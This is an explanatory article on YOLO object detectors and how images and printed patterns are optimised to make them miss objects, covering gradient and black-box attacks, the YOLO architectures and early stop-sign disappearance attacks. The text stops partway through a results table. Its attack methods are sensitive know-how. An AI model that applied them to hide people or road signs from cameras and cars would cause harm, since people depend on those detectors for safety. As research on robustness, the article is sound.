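# YOLO object detectors and their use as targets for adversarial image optimisation

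## What a detector reports and how an image can be optimised against it

YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", is a family of neural networks that find and label the objects in an image. The first version appeared in 2015, and engineers have since built its successors into security cameras, drones, robots and experimental cars. An adversarial image is one altered to make a network give a wrong answer. YOLO became a common target for such images because anyone can download a trained copy and calculate how each pixel affects its output. Researchers have used that calculation to design images, and later printed patterns, that make a detector miss a person in plain view.

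An object detector takes an image and outputs a list of detections. As Ramos and Sappa explain in *A Decade of You Only Look Once (YOLO) for Object Detection* (2025), each detection has a bounding box (four numbers for its position and size), a class label such as "person" or "car", and a confidence between 0 and 1. In many YOLO versions, part of that confidence comes from an objectness score, a separate output for whether the box contains any object. An image classifier has a simpler job because it gives the whole image one label, on the assumption that a single object dominates it, whereas a detector has to locate any number of objects, possibly including several of the same class.

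Some early detectors ran a classifier on hundreds or thousands of windows cut from the image. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that may contain something and then classify each region. YOLO is a one-stage detector, which predicts all the boxes and labels in a single pass through the network. This makes it fast, which matters because a camera that records 30 frames a second leaves about 33 milliseconds to process each frame, and a car or drone must often do this on a small on-board computer. *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (Terven and Cordova-Esparza, 2023) lists driving, video surveillance, traffic monitoring and drone imagery among YOLO's uses.

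### From many boxes to one

The raw output of most detectors contains several boxes for each object, so a clean-up step removes the duplicates. This step measures how much two boxes overlap, usually by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that don't overlap have an IoU of 0.

The clean-up step is non-maximum suppression (NMS). It first discards every box below a chosen confidence threshold. Then it moves the box with the highest confidence to the final list and deletes all remaining boxes whose IoU with it exceeds a second threshold. It repeats these two steps until no boxes remain.

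Suppose a detector puts two boxes on one pedestrian, each 100 pixels wide and 200 tall. Box A has a confidence of 0.95. Box B is 10 pixels further to the right and has a confidence of 0.80. The boxes share 18,000 pixels (90 by 200) and together cover 22,000, so their IoU is about 0.82. Both pass a confidence threshold of 0.5. NMS then keeps A and, if the overlap limit is also 0.5, deletes B, so the detector reports one pedestrian.

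The procedure has a known weakness: it can delete a correct box when two objects overlap heavily. *Soft-NMS* (Bodla, Singh and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a photograph of horses in which two heavily overlapping boxes have scores of 0.95 and 0.8. A strict overlap limit would delete the lower-scoring box even if it belonged to a second animal. For an attacker, it matters more that box B can survive when box A disappears. If an altered image pushes A below the confidence threshold but doesn't affect B, nothing deletes B, and the detector still reports the pedestrian, now at 0.80.

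### Measuring accuracy

Researchers score a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that people have drawn. A prediction counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU with a human-drawn box exceeds a set value, often 0.5. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. If a street scene holds ten pedestrians and the detector reports eight boxes, six of them correct, precision is 0.75 and recall is 0.6. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision, because the detector reports more boxes, including more wrong ones.

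Average precision (AP) removes the dependence on any one threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold varies:

$$\text{AP} = \int_0^1 \text{precision}(r)\,dr$$

Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes, though many papers call both AP. AP50 uses an IoU threshold of 0.5, while the stricter standard figure averages AP over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The first two YOLO versions reported results on PASCAL VOC, an older dataset with 20 object categories, and later versions reported them on COCO. Terven and Cordova-Esparza warn that the two benchmarks compute AP differently, which makes their scores hard to compare.

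Papers on attacks also use AP, often beside an attack success rate, which counts how many objects go undetected at one fixed threshold. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) reports both, because a success rate is easy to interpret but depends on a hand-picked threshold. AP falls when an altered image causes false alarms as well as when objects go undetected, so a drop in AP does not show how many objects the detector missed.

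COCO is one of two datasets that recur throughout this research. Lin, Maire and colleagues introduced it in *Microsoft COCO* (2014), and it holds 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes with 2.5 million labelled objects. Its designers chose 91 categories and released 80, which are the classes a standard YOLO network can report. The pictures are deliberately cluttered, with an average of 7.7 labelled objects each, compared with fewer than three in PASCAL VOC. People are by far the most common class, making up nearly 270,000 of the 886,000 objects in the training and validation images of the 2014 release.

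INRIA Person is far smaller and covers only pedestrians. dbcollection's *INRIA Pedestrian* page lists 614 entries for training and 288 for testing. The dataset was the most popular public benchmark for pedestrian detection when *Pedestrian Detection* proposed a harder successor, and attack researchers kept using it. Wu and colleagues optimised patterns on COCO, then tested them on INRIA to see whether they still worked on a different dataset. Differences of a point or two between attacks mean little on a test set this small.

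### Treating pixels as the variables

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the millions of numbers that determine its output. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how wrong the network with weights $\theta$ is about image $x$ when the right answer is $y$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. Training repeatedly moves the weights a small step against this gradient.

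An attacker turns this around. The weights stay fixed, the pixels become the variables, and the same procedure that trains networks (backpropagation) delivers the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the attack to a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

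The sign function keeps only whether each pixel should go up or down, and every pixel then moves by the same small amount $\varepsilon$. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.007, about the smallest brightness step that an 8-bit image can store, changed the class predicted by GoogLeNet, an image classifier.

Small changes to an image can greatly change a model's output because their effects add up across pixels. In a linear model, the output is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average magnitude $m$. Changing each value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the output increases it by $\varepsilon m n$. This increase grows with the number of values, and a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels has more than 1.2 million. Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect because its contributions to the sum mostly cancel out. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues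 argued that they are close enough for the same reasoning to apply, and the success of the one-step attack supports their argument.

Whether to add or subtract the step depends on the loss. FGSM as written adds it, to raise the loss for the correct answer. An attacker who wants an object to go undetected can instead lower the detector's confidence in that object by subtracting the step along the gradient of that confidence. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) gives the subtracting form, for pushing a classifier towards a chosen wrong label, and stresses that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than optimal.

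Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the stronger version. It takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the experiment allows. The projection $\Pi$ brings the image back inside the allowed set whenever a step takes it outside. If a pixel starts at 120 and may move by at most 8, five upward steps of 2 would raise it to 130, but the projection limits it to 128.

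Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much PGD's starting point matters by running it from 100,000 random starts on each of five example images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but the final losses were tightly clustered. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. Their evidence came from classifiers of handwritten digits and very small photographs, so it only suggests that the same holds for detectors. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls PGD the standard benchmark attack for testing defences.

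### What the attacker can change and observe

The allowed set $\mathcal{S}$ determines the kind of attack. In early work, it permitted only tiny changes, anywhere in the image. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, show an example in which every colour value changes by less than 10 on the scale from 0 to 255, too little for a viewer to notice. On one version of Faster R-CNN, changes of this sort cut mAP from 72.1% to 3.4%. When the researchers shuffled the same changes at random across the image, mAP was 72.0%, so the damage came almost entirely from the arrangement of the changes rather than their size.

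An adversarial patch can change pixels by any amount, but only inside a limited region. It is conspicuous, often a garish rectangle, but someone can print it and carry it in front of a camera. A faint change to the whole image requires access to the image file after the camera has recorded it, because nobody can shift the brightness of an entire street by just two or three levels. Wu and colleagues list cameras, resolution, lighting, distance and viewing angle as difficulties that affect printed patches but not digital files. Patches also need a loss that works across many photographs at once, which researchers began to study seriously in 2019.

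Attacks differ as well in what the attacker knows. White-box access means having the network's weights and therefore its gradients. With YOLO this is the easy case, because the developers publish the weights. Black-box access means submitting images and reading what comes back. *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection* (2022) divides black-box attacks into three groups:

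- Transfer attacks optimise the image on a substitute network, in the hope that it also works on the real target.
- Score-based attacks read the confidences that the target returns.
- Decision-based attacks read only its labels.

An attacker who can read the confidence can use trial and error instead of the gradient. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) describes a method in which the attacker picks a random direction from a fixed set, adds a small step in that direction to the image or subtracts it, and uses the returned confidence to judge the result. The code takes fewer than 20 lines, and it worked on Google's commercial image-recognition service. The method needs many queries because it learns about one direction at a time, whereas one backward pass through an open network gives the slope for every pixel at once.

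Later attacks need less information from the detector, so secrecy may protect it less. *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack* (2022) needs only the returned boxes and their top scores. *Out-of-the-box* (2025) uses only class labels, and on YOLO its methods succeeded at least 2.3 times as often as undirected changes of comparable size.

### Why a detector is harder to fool than a classifier

To fool a classifier, an attacker has to change one answer. To hide an object from a detector, the attacker has to deal with every box that could stand for it. Write $s_i(x)$ for the confidence of candidate box $i$ in image $x$, and $T$ for the confidence threshold. The object goes unreported only if

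$$\max_{i} s_i(x) < T$$

where $i$ runs over all the candidates that overlap the object enough to represent it. Wu and colleagues put their number at hundreds or thousands. An attack that defeats 999 of them and leaves one above the threshold has failed, for the reason that box B showed earlier: NMS removes duplicates only while a stronger box survives.

Xie and colleagues found that attacking only the roughly 300 regions that Faster R-CNN proposed per image could fail, because the altered image produced new proposals that the network still classified correctly. They raised the overlap limit for proposals from 0.70 to 0.90, which left around 3,000 regions to attack together and made the attack much more reliable. The search-based *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack* had a similar problem, in which a second box appeared beside the one it had just suppressed.

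Attacking many candidate boxes is easier than their number suggests, though. Neighbouring boxes cover nearly the same pixels and draw on the same internal features, so a change that lowers one score tends to lower those around it. Xie and colleagues relied on this effect by attacking 3,000 regions, so that almost any other plausible box lay within a few pixels of one of them. With a suitable loss, full access to the network and freedom to alter every pixel, they cut mAP from 72.1% to 3.4% in at most 150 steps per image.

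The operator of a detector can also make an attack harder by lowering the threshold $T$. The attacker must then reduce the confidence of every candidate further, but the detector raises more false alarms on ordinary images. The design of each YOLO version determines how many candidates it produces and which scores make up their confidence.

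## 2015 to 2018: how the first three YOLO versions find objects

Joseph Redmon, a graduate student at the University of Washington, developed the first three versions of YOLO with his adviser, Ali Farhadi. Two other co-authors worked on the first version. All three networks divide the image into a grid and output a fixed number of candidate boxes, with scores, at every grid cell. The number of boxes and the meaning of the scores changed between versions, and both affect what an attacker has to do to hide an object.

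### What YOLO replaced

*Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) introduced R-CNN. R-CNN first used a separate algorithm, Selective Search, to merge similar neighbouring pixels into about 2,000 regions that might contain an object. It then warped each region to 227 by 227 pixels, ran a neural network on it and scored the result for every class. It reached 53.3% mAP on PASCAL VOC 2012 and took 13 seconds per image on a graphics processor (GPU). *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015) reported that R-CNN took 47 seconds per image with a larger network, VGG16.

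R-CNN was slow because it ran its network separately on every region, even where regions overlapped. Fast R-CNN instead ran its convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position, once over the whole image, and took each region's features from the shared result. This cut the network's time to 0.3 seconds per image, but Selective Search still needed about 2 seconds. In *Faster R-CNN*, Ren, He and colleagues (2015) replaced Selective Search with a small network that proposed regions in about 10 milliseconds. They acknowledged that the comparison was uneven, since Selective Search ran on an ordinary processor and their network on a GPU. The whole system processed 5 frames per second and still had to classify 300 proposals per image in a second stage.

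In *You Only Look Once*, Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015) dropped region proposals and trained one network to predict boxes and class probabilities directly from pixels. The table gives the figures that the first two YOLO papers reported on the VOC 2007 test set.

| Detector | mAP (%) | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| Fast R-CNN | 70.0 | 0.5 |
| Faster R-CNN (VGG16) | 73.2 | 7 |
| YOLOv1 | 63.4 | 45 |
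| Fast YOLO, a smaller YOLOv1 | 52.7 | 155 |
| YOLOv2 at 416 pixels | 76.8 | 67 |
| YOLOv2 at 544 pixels | 78.6 | 40 |

The speeds are only a rough guide because they depend on the hardware. Redmon and colleagues timed Faster R-CNN at 7 frames a second, where its developers had measured 5. But the gap between 7 and YOLOv1's 45 is too large for hardware to explain. YOLOv1 gave up accuracy for speed, and badly placed boxes accounted for more of its errors than all other causes combined. However, Fast R-CNN was almost three times as likely as YOLOv1 to report an object where there was only background.

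### YOLOv1: a grid with two boxes per cell

YOLOv1 resizes the image to 448 by 448 pixels and divides it into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each 64 pixels wide. During training, the cell that contains the centre of an object is responsible for detecting it. Each cell outputs 30 numbers:

- five for each of two boxes: the centre of the box relative to the cell ($x$, $y$), its width and height as fractions of the image ($w$, $h$), and a score;
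- 20 class probabilities, one for each PASCAL VOC category, which both boxes share.

The full output is 7 by 7 by 30, or 1,470 numbers describing 98 boxes. The network has 24 convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers, which link every output to the whole image. Changing pixels far from a person can therefore affect that person's score.

The 2015 paper calls the score of each box its "confidence", but Redmon and Farhadi renamed it objectness in the next version. The target for this score combines two things: whether the box contains an object, and how well the box fits it. The class probabilities are conditional, meaning that they give the chance of each class on the assumption that the cell contains an object. Multiplying the two gives the final confidence for class $c$:

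$$\text{confidence}(c) = \Pr(c \mid \text{object}) \times \underbrace{\Pr(\text{object}) \times \text{IoU}}_{\text{objectness}}$$

A box with an objectness of 0.8 in a cell with a "person" probability of 0.9 has a confidence of 0.72 as a person.

Training needs a target for all 98 boxes. Where an object's centre falls in a cell, the procedure picks whichever of the cell's two boxes currently overlaps the object more. Write $\mathbb{1}_{ij}=1$ for a chosen box $j$ in cell $i$ and 0 for any other, $\mathbb{1}_i=1$ for a cell with an object, $o$ for objectness and $p$ for a class probability, with hats on the targets. The loss is then

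$$
\begin{aligned}
L ={}& 5\sum_{i,j}\mathbb{1}_{ij}\big[(x_{ij}-\hat x_{i})^2+(y_{ij}-\hat y_{i})^2\big]\\
&+5\sum_{i,j}\mathbb{1}_{ij}\Big[\big(\sqrt{w_{ij}}-\sqrt{\hat w_{i}}\big)^2+\big(\sqrt{h_{ij}}-\sqrt{\hat h_{i}}\big)^2\Big]\\
&+\sum_{i,j}\mathbb{1}_{ij}(o_{ij}-\hat o_{ij})^2+0.5\sum_{i,j}(1-\mathbb{1}_{ij})\,o_{ij}^2\\
&+\sum_{i}\mathbb{1}_{i}\sum_{c}\big(p_i(c)-\hat p_i(c)\big)^2
\end{aligned}
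$$

The first line penalises a misplaced centre and the second a wrong size. The square roots increase the penalty for an error in a small box. Predicting a width of 0.09 instead of 0.04 is penalised over ten times as much as predicting 0.69 instead of 0.64, although both are off by 0.05. The third line trains objectness, and its target is the actual IoU for a chosen box and 0 for every other box. In a picture of three people, 95 of the 98 boxes usually have a target of 0. Their errors are multiplied by 0.5 because, at full weight, they outweighed the errors of the few boxes that have an object to match and made training unstable. The last line trains the class probabilities, but only in cells that contain an object.

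Since each cell has a single set of class probabilities, YOLOv1 cannot detect both a person and a dog whose centres fall in the same cell. Redmon and colleagues noted that it struggled with small objects in groups, such as flocks of birds. The coarse grid produced few duplicates, and NMS, the step that deletes overlapping boxes, added only 2 to 3 points of mAP.

### YOLOv2: boxes that start from a preset shape

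A year later, *YOLO9000* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2016) replaced the fully connected layers with convolutional ones and adopted anchor boxes from Faster R-CNN. An anchor box is a preset width and height. The network now predicts how far to stretch or shrink the anchor, instead of predicting an object's size directly.

Faster R-CNN used anchors chosen by hand. Redmon and Farhadi instead grouped the labelled boxes in the training data by shape, using 1 − IoU as the distance between two boxes, and took the centre of each group as an anchor. Five anchors found this way fitted the objects in VOC 2007 as well as nine chosen by hand, with an average IoU of 61.0% against 60.9%.

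For each anchor, the network outputs four raw numbers for the box, $t_x$, $t_y$, $t_w$ and $t_h$, and a fifth, $t_o$, for objectness. If the cell lies $c_x$ columns from the left and $c_y$ rows from the top, and the anchor measures $p_w$ by $p_h$, the decoded box has

$$\text{centre} = \big(c_x+\sigma(t_x),\; c_y+\sigma(t_y)\big), \qquad \text{size} = \big(p_w\,e^{t_w},\; p_h\,e^{t_h}\big), \qquad \text{objectness} = \sigma(t_o)$$

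Here $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1 and so keeps the centre of the box inside its own cell. In Faster R-CNN's formula, a box could move anywhere in the image, and Redmon and Farhadi found that this made early training unstable. Together, constraining the centre and choosing the anchors by clustering raised mAP by almost 5 points.

As in YOLOv1, the objectness target was the IoU between the predicted box and the object. Each anchor now had its own set of class probabilities, so one cell could report objects of different classes. Switching to anchors raised recall from 81% to 88% in an intermediate model but lowered mAP from 69.5% to 69.2%.

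YOLOv2 also has a new feature extractor, Darknet-19, with 19 convolutional layers. It needs 5.58 billion operations for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, compared with 8.52 billion for YOLOv1's network and 30.69 billion for VGG16. It shrinks the image by a factor of 32, so a 416-pixel input gives a grid of 13 by 13. Because the network has no fully connected layers, the same weights work at other input sizes, and training switched between sizes from 320 to 608 pixels. Users could trade accuracy for speed by changing the input size.

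YOLO9000 is a variant that learned more than 9,000 categories, most of them from pictures with a class label but no boxes. It learned to find new kinds of animal well, and Redmon and Farhadi attributed this to objectness carrying over from the animals in COCO. It did badly on clothing such as sunglasses, for which COCO has no boxes. These results suggest that objectness depends on what the training data labels as an object but isn't tied to any one class.

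### YOLOv3: three grids and independent class scores

For an input of 416 by 416 pixels, YOLOv3 predicts boxes on three grids of 13 by 13, 26 by 26 and 52 by 52 cells, with three anchors per cell. Coarser grids handle larger objects. To build the finer grids, the network enlarges its late features, which carry more information about what an object is, and joins them to earlier features that retain more detail. *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) reported that AP on small objects in COCO rose from 5.0% with YOLOv2 to 18.3%. AP50 rose from 44.0% to 57.9%, about level with RetinaNet, a one-stage detector that took nearly four times as long per image.

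Part of the gain probably came from a larger network, Darknet-53, which has 53 convolutional layers and shortcut connections that carry features past some of them. It chose the correct label out of 1,000 for 77.2% of ImageNet images, compared with 74.1% for Darknet-19, but ran at less than half the speed.

YOLOv3 scores each of COCO's 80 classes independently, using a separate sigmoid for each. YOLOv2 used a softmax, a function that makes the scores of all classes add up to 1, so the "person" score could fall only if another class's score rose. Redmon and Farhadi made the change because labels can overlap, so a box may correctly be both "woman" and "person". With YOLOv3, an attacker can lower the "person" score without raising any other class's score.

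YOLOv3 also changed the objectness target. Training assigns each object to the anchor that overlaps it most, and the target for that anchor is 1, however well the predicted box fits. Other anchors have a target of 0, except those that overlap an object by more than a set IoU, which the objectness loss ignores. Redmon and Farhadi give this limit as 0.5, while *Car Detection using Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018) gives 0.7 for the implementation. A review, *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* (2024), calls the new target a hard label, in contrast to the soft IoU label of the earlier versions. Because the targets differ, the same confidence threshold is not equally strict in YOLOv2 and YOLOv3. If a box overlaps a person with an IoU of 0.7, a perfectly trained YOLOv2 would give it an objectness of 0.7, whereas YOLOv3 would be trained towards 1.

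Anchors without an object contribute nothing to the class loss. A patch of sky could therefore have a "person" score of 0.9, and only a low objectness score would keep it out of the results. Redmon and Farhadi tried focal loss, a method for stopping easy background examples from dominating training, but it lowered mAP by about 2 points. They suspected that the separate objectness score might already be limiting the effect of those examples, but they weren't sure.

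### From raw outputs to a reported person

Suppose YOLOv3 processes a street scene at 416 by 416 pixels. This example uses the 59 by 119 pixel anchor of the cell at column 12 and row 9 (counting from 0) on the 26 by 26 grid, where each cell is 16 pixels wide. The raw outputs below are invented for illustration.

| Output | Raw value | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, horizontal | 0.4 | (σ(0.4) + 12) × 16 | 201.6 pixels |
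| Centre, vertical | −0.2 | (σ(−0.2) + 9) × 16 | 151.2 pixels |
| Width | 0.1 | 59 × e^0.1 | 65.2 pixels |
| Height | 0.3 | 119 × e^0.3 | 160.6 pixels |
| Objectness | 3.0 | σ(3.0) | 0.953 |
| "Person" score | 2.5 | σ(2.5) | 0.924 |
| "Bicycle" score | −4.0 | σ(−4.0) | 0.018 |

The confidence for "person" is 0.953 × 0.924, or about 0.88, and for "bicycle" it is about 0.02. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector keeps the box as a person and reports it unless a "person" box with higher confidence overlaps it too much.

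The confidence is a product, so an attacker can reduce it by lowering either factor. The detector discards the box if its raw objectness falls from 3.0 to below about 0.16, or if the raw "person" score falls from 2.5 to below about 0.10. Moderately lowering both factors, to 0.70 each, also works because the confidence is then 0.49. Lowering objectness suppresses the box for all 80 classes, whereas lowering the "person" score may still let the detector report another class there.

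### From 98 candidate boxes to 10,647

The number of candidates follows from the grids:

| Version | Input (pixels) | Cells × boxes per cell | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv1 | 448 | 7² × 2 | 98 |
| YOLOv2 | 416 | 13² × 5 | 845 |
| YOLOv3 | 416 | (13² + 26² + 52²) × 3 | 10,647 |

The *YOLO9000* paper mentions "more than a thousand" boxes, probably because that passage describes a trial with more anchors. The count also depends on the input size. At 608 pixels, YOLOv3 has 22,743 candidates.

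Far fewer candidates are relevant to any one person. The person in the example fills about 6% of the picture, and that area contains the centres of roughly 6 candidates in YOLOv1, 51 in YOLOv2 and 640 in YOLOv3. Most of these start from an anchor of the wrong size and score close to 0 on an unaltered image, so an attack has to lower the scores of far fewer.

An attack on YOLOv3 still has to lower a cluster of scores, possibly on more than one grid, partly because of how training treats near misses. In the example, the same anchor one cell higher overlaps the person by about 0.67. Under the 0.5 rule, the objectness loss ignores this box, so training does not push its score down. If an attack removes the main box, this near miss can replace it, like box B in the earlier pedestrian example. Neighbouring scores tend to fall together, so the count alone is not enough to conclude that YOLOv3 is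 harder to fool than YOLOv1.

### Redmon's departure and the later use of the name

Redmon and Farhadi ended the *YOLOv3* paper by asking what people would do with such detectors. They worried about surveillance and military use, and disclosed in a footnote that they had funding from Google and the US Office of Naval Research. In February 2020 Redmon announced on Twitter that he had stopped doing computer vision research. He wrote that he had loved the work, but that its military applications and the privacy concerns "eventually became impossible to ignore", as quoted in The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits*. He made the remark during an argument about a new rule at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, that researchers should discuss the social effects of their work, according to Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020). He has since returned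 to image analysis, and his website lists him as a research scientist at the non-profit institute Ai2, where he works on models for environmental monitoring.

Others could continue the series after he left because the code was public and nobody controlled the name. Alexey Bochkovskiy, Chien-Yao Wang and Hong-Yuan Mark Liao published YOLOv4 in April 2020. Within weeks, the company Ultralytics released YOLOv5. Clark (2020), in *Import AI 201*, described a dispute over its benchmarks, its marketing and whether it was a true successor to YOLOv4. Ultralytics released YOLOv8 in 2023, YOLO11 in 2024 and, according to its announcement, YOLO26 on 14 January 2026. Engineers at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, developed YOLOv6. The YOLOv4 team published YOLOv7 two months before the YOLOv6 paper appeared. Other research groups released YOLOv10 in 2024 and YOLOv12 in 2025.

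A higher version number doesn't mean that a detector descends from the one before it. YOLOv5 and YOLOv7 come from different teams with different training code, so a difference in how easily an attack fools them may have nothing to do with one being newer.

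## 2017 and 2018: the first attacks and the doubt that they mattered

When YOLOv2 appeared in December 2016, attacks on image classifiers were three years old, but almost nobody had tried to fool a detector. In March 2017, Xie and colleagues introduced Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), an attack on Faster R-CNN. Within months, a group at the University of Illinois argued that such attacks would do little harm on a real road. The stop-sign attacks of 2018 were largely a response to that argument.

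### What the first digital attack optimised

DAG treats detection as many classifications at once. It collects the candidate regions that overlap an object and score above 0.1 for its correct class $c_n$, and assigns each region a wrong class $c'_n$ at random. Write $f_c(x,n)$ for the raw score of class $c$ in region $n$ of image $x$. DAG then minimises

$$L(x)=\sum_{n\in A}\big[f_{c_n}(x,n)-f_{c'_n}(x,n)\big]$$

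where $A$ contains only the regions that the network still labels correctly. DAG updates $A$ after every step, so the later steps concentrate on the regions that have held out. On two versions of Faster R-CNN it needed fewer than 50 steps on average. Because it raises a wrong score while lowering the right one, it makes the detector mislabel objects rather than overlook them.

The altered images worked poorly on other architectures. Changes optimised on a Faster R-CNN with a small feature extractor, ZFNet, cut the mAP of a second ZFNet version from 61.1% to 22.2%, but lowered a VGG16 version's mAP only from 69.1% to 66.0%. Adding together the changes made for ZFNet and for VGG16 worked against both. Xie and colleagues did not test YOLO, and they altered image files, not objects in front of a camera.

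### The case against worrying

Other researchers had already found that printed adversarial images still fooled classifiers when photographed from straight ahead. But a moving car's camera views a road sign from a constantly changing distance and angle. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that an adversarial pattern would work only within a narrow range of views. The car would recognise the sign correctly in most frames, and a majority vote over recent frames would correct the rest.

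To test this, they cropped stop signs out of 100 photographs and used three methods to optimise a pattern for each against YOLO. They printed the results on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. Because the prints were small, these distances correspond to a few metres from a real sign.

| Printed sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| One large gradient step | 57% | 29% |
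| Many small steps | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS, a search that also keeps the change small | 34% | 33% |

At 1.5 metres the patterns made no difference, but YOLO missed most of the unaltered signs at that distance too, so there were few detections for an attack to prevent. At 0.5 metres, the attack with many small steps more than halved the detection rate. The researchers also fixed large prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with YOLO running in the car. The detector rarely made a mistake. In the one case they describe, it mistook the sign for a sports ball in two frames.

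The attack was weak for two reasons. Each pattern was optimised for a single view, in which the sign filled the picture. The loss also pushed YOLO's entire output towards zero, including box coordinates that do not affect whether a sign is detected. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that targeting the entire output was wasteful and proposed attacking only the stop-sign scores in future. Their experiment is good evidence that a pattern made for one view fails in others. They explicitly left open whether some other pattern could work across many views.

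Ivan Evtimov, Kevin Eykholt and others soon produced printed stop signs that fooled sign classifiers from several distances and angles. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the same photographs and videos for *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Both detectors detected the altered signs about as well as real ones.

Lu and colleagues attributed the difference between classifiers and detectors to cropping. Evtimov's team had cut each sign out of the picture and resized it to 32 by 32 pixels before classifying it, which removes most of the effect of distance. A detector has to locate the sign itself, and its boxes are rarely exact, so the pattern's position within the box varies. YOLO also uses pixels outside the box. Lu and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet shown a physical object that could fool a detector,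 though they did not claim that detectors were immune. However, Evtimov's team had optimised the signs against two small classifiers, so the signs may have failed against detectors only because they did not transfer to other networks.

### Expectation over transformation

The first reply came less than a week later, on 17 July. OpenAI's *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017) presented pictures that fooled a classifier at many scales and angles. The researchers agreed that ordinary adversarial images are fragile, and reported that a zoom of 0.2% could weaken one.

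Their method was expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) set out in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Instead of optimising a pattern $p$ for one picture, the attacker chooses a range $T$ of simulated views, such as rotations, sizes and lighting levels, and minimises the average loss over them:

$$\min_p\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[J(t(p))\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d\big(t(p),t(p_0)\big)\big]$$

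Here $t(p)$ is the pattern as it looks in view $t$, and $J$ is the attacker's loss. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises visible differences $d$ from the original appearance $p_0$. At each step, the attacker draws some views at random, computes the gradient through each and moves the pattern along the average gradient.

Suppose one pattern lowers a detector's score from 0.9 to 0.1 at one distance but leaves it at 0.9 at nine others, for an average of 0.82. A second pattern lowers the score to 0.3 at all ten distances. EOT would select the second pattern because its average is lower, even though the first works better at one distance.

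In simulation, the classifier assigned the attackers' chosen label to an average of 96% of random views of flat images and 83% of views of three-dimensional objects. Athalye and colleagues also 3D-printed a turtle that the classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. A wider range of views generally required a larger, more visible change to the object. These tests all used a classifier, so they addressed the objection about distance and angle but not the one about a detector's shifting boxes.

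In December 2017, three of the four Illinois researchers fooled a detector themselves in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They used frames from videos of real stop signs to create patterns that lowered Faster R-CNN's highest stop-sign score in each frame, averaged over all the frames. The patterns also worked in new videos when the researchers inserted them digitally. Of three printed versions, only the most heavily altered clearly worked. The detector found it in 78 of 209 frames, compared with 151 of 205 for a real sign nearby. Patterns confined to a small part of the sign mostly failed. The researchers suggested that a detector's box-prediction step acts as a natural defence.

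### Stop signs that detectors missed

The team behind the classifier signs then attacked YOLOv2 directly. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, called their method a disappearance attack. Their version of YOLOv2 had a grid of 19 by 19 cells with five boxes each, which gives 1,805 candidates. The loss was the highest stop-sign probability among them:

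$$J_d(x)=\max_{i} P_i(\text{stop sign}\mid x)$$

This is the score that an attacker has to push below the threshold. The gradient of a maximum comes only from the highest-scoring box, so once that box's score drops below another's, the next step acts on the new highest-scoring box.

In early trials, the patterns stopped working when the sign moved to another part of the image, where different grid cells had to detect it. The researchers therefore placed and rotated the sign at random during optimisation, and minimised

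$$\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(p)+\mathrm{NPS}(p)+\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[J_d(t(p))\big]$$

Total variation (TV) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Penalising it gives smoother patterns, which a camera can resolve from further away. The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

They printed two kinds of pattern, a poster that covered the whole sign and a pair of rectangular stickers. They then filmed each sign while approaching it from about 9 metres. The table gives the share of video frames in which the detector found no stop sign. They optimised the patterns using only YOLOv2, so the Faster R-CNN rows measure how well the attack transfers to another detector.

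| Detector and setting | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|
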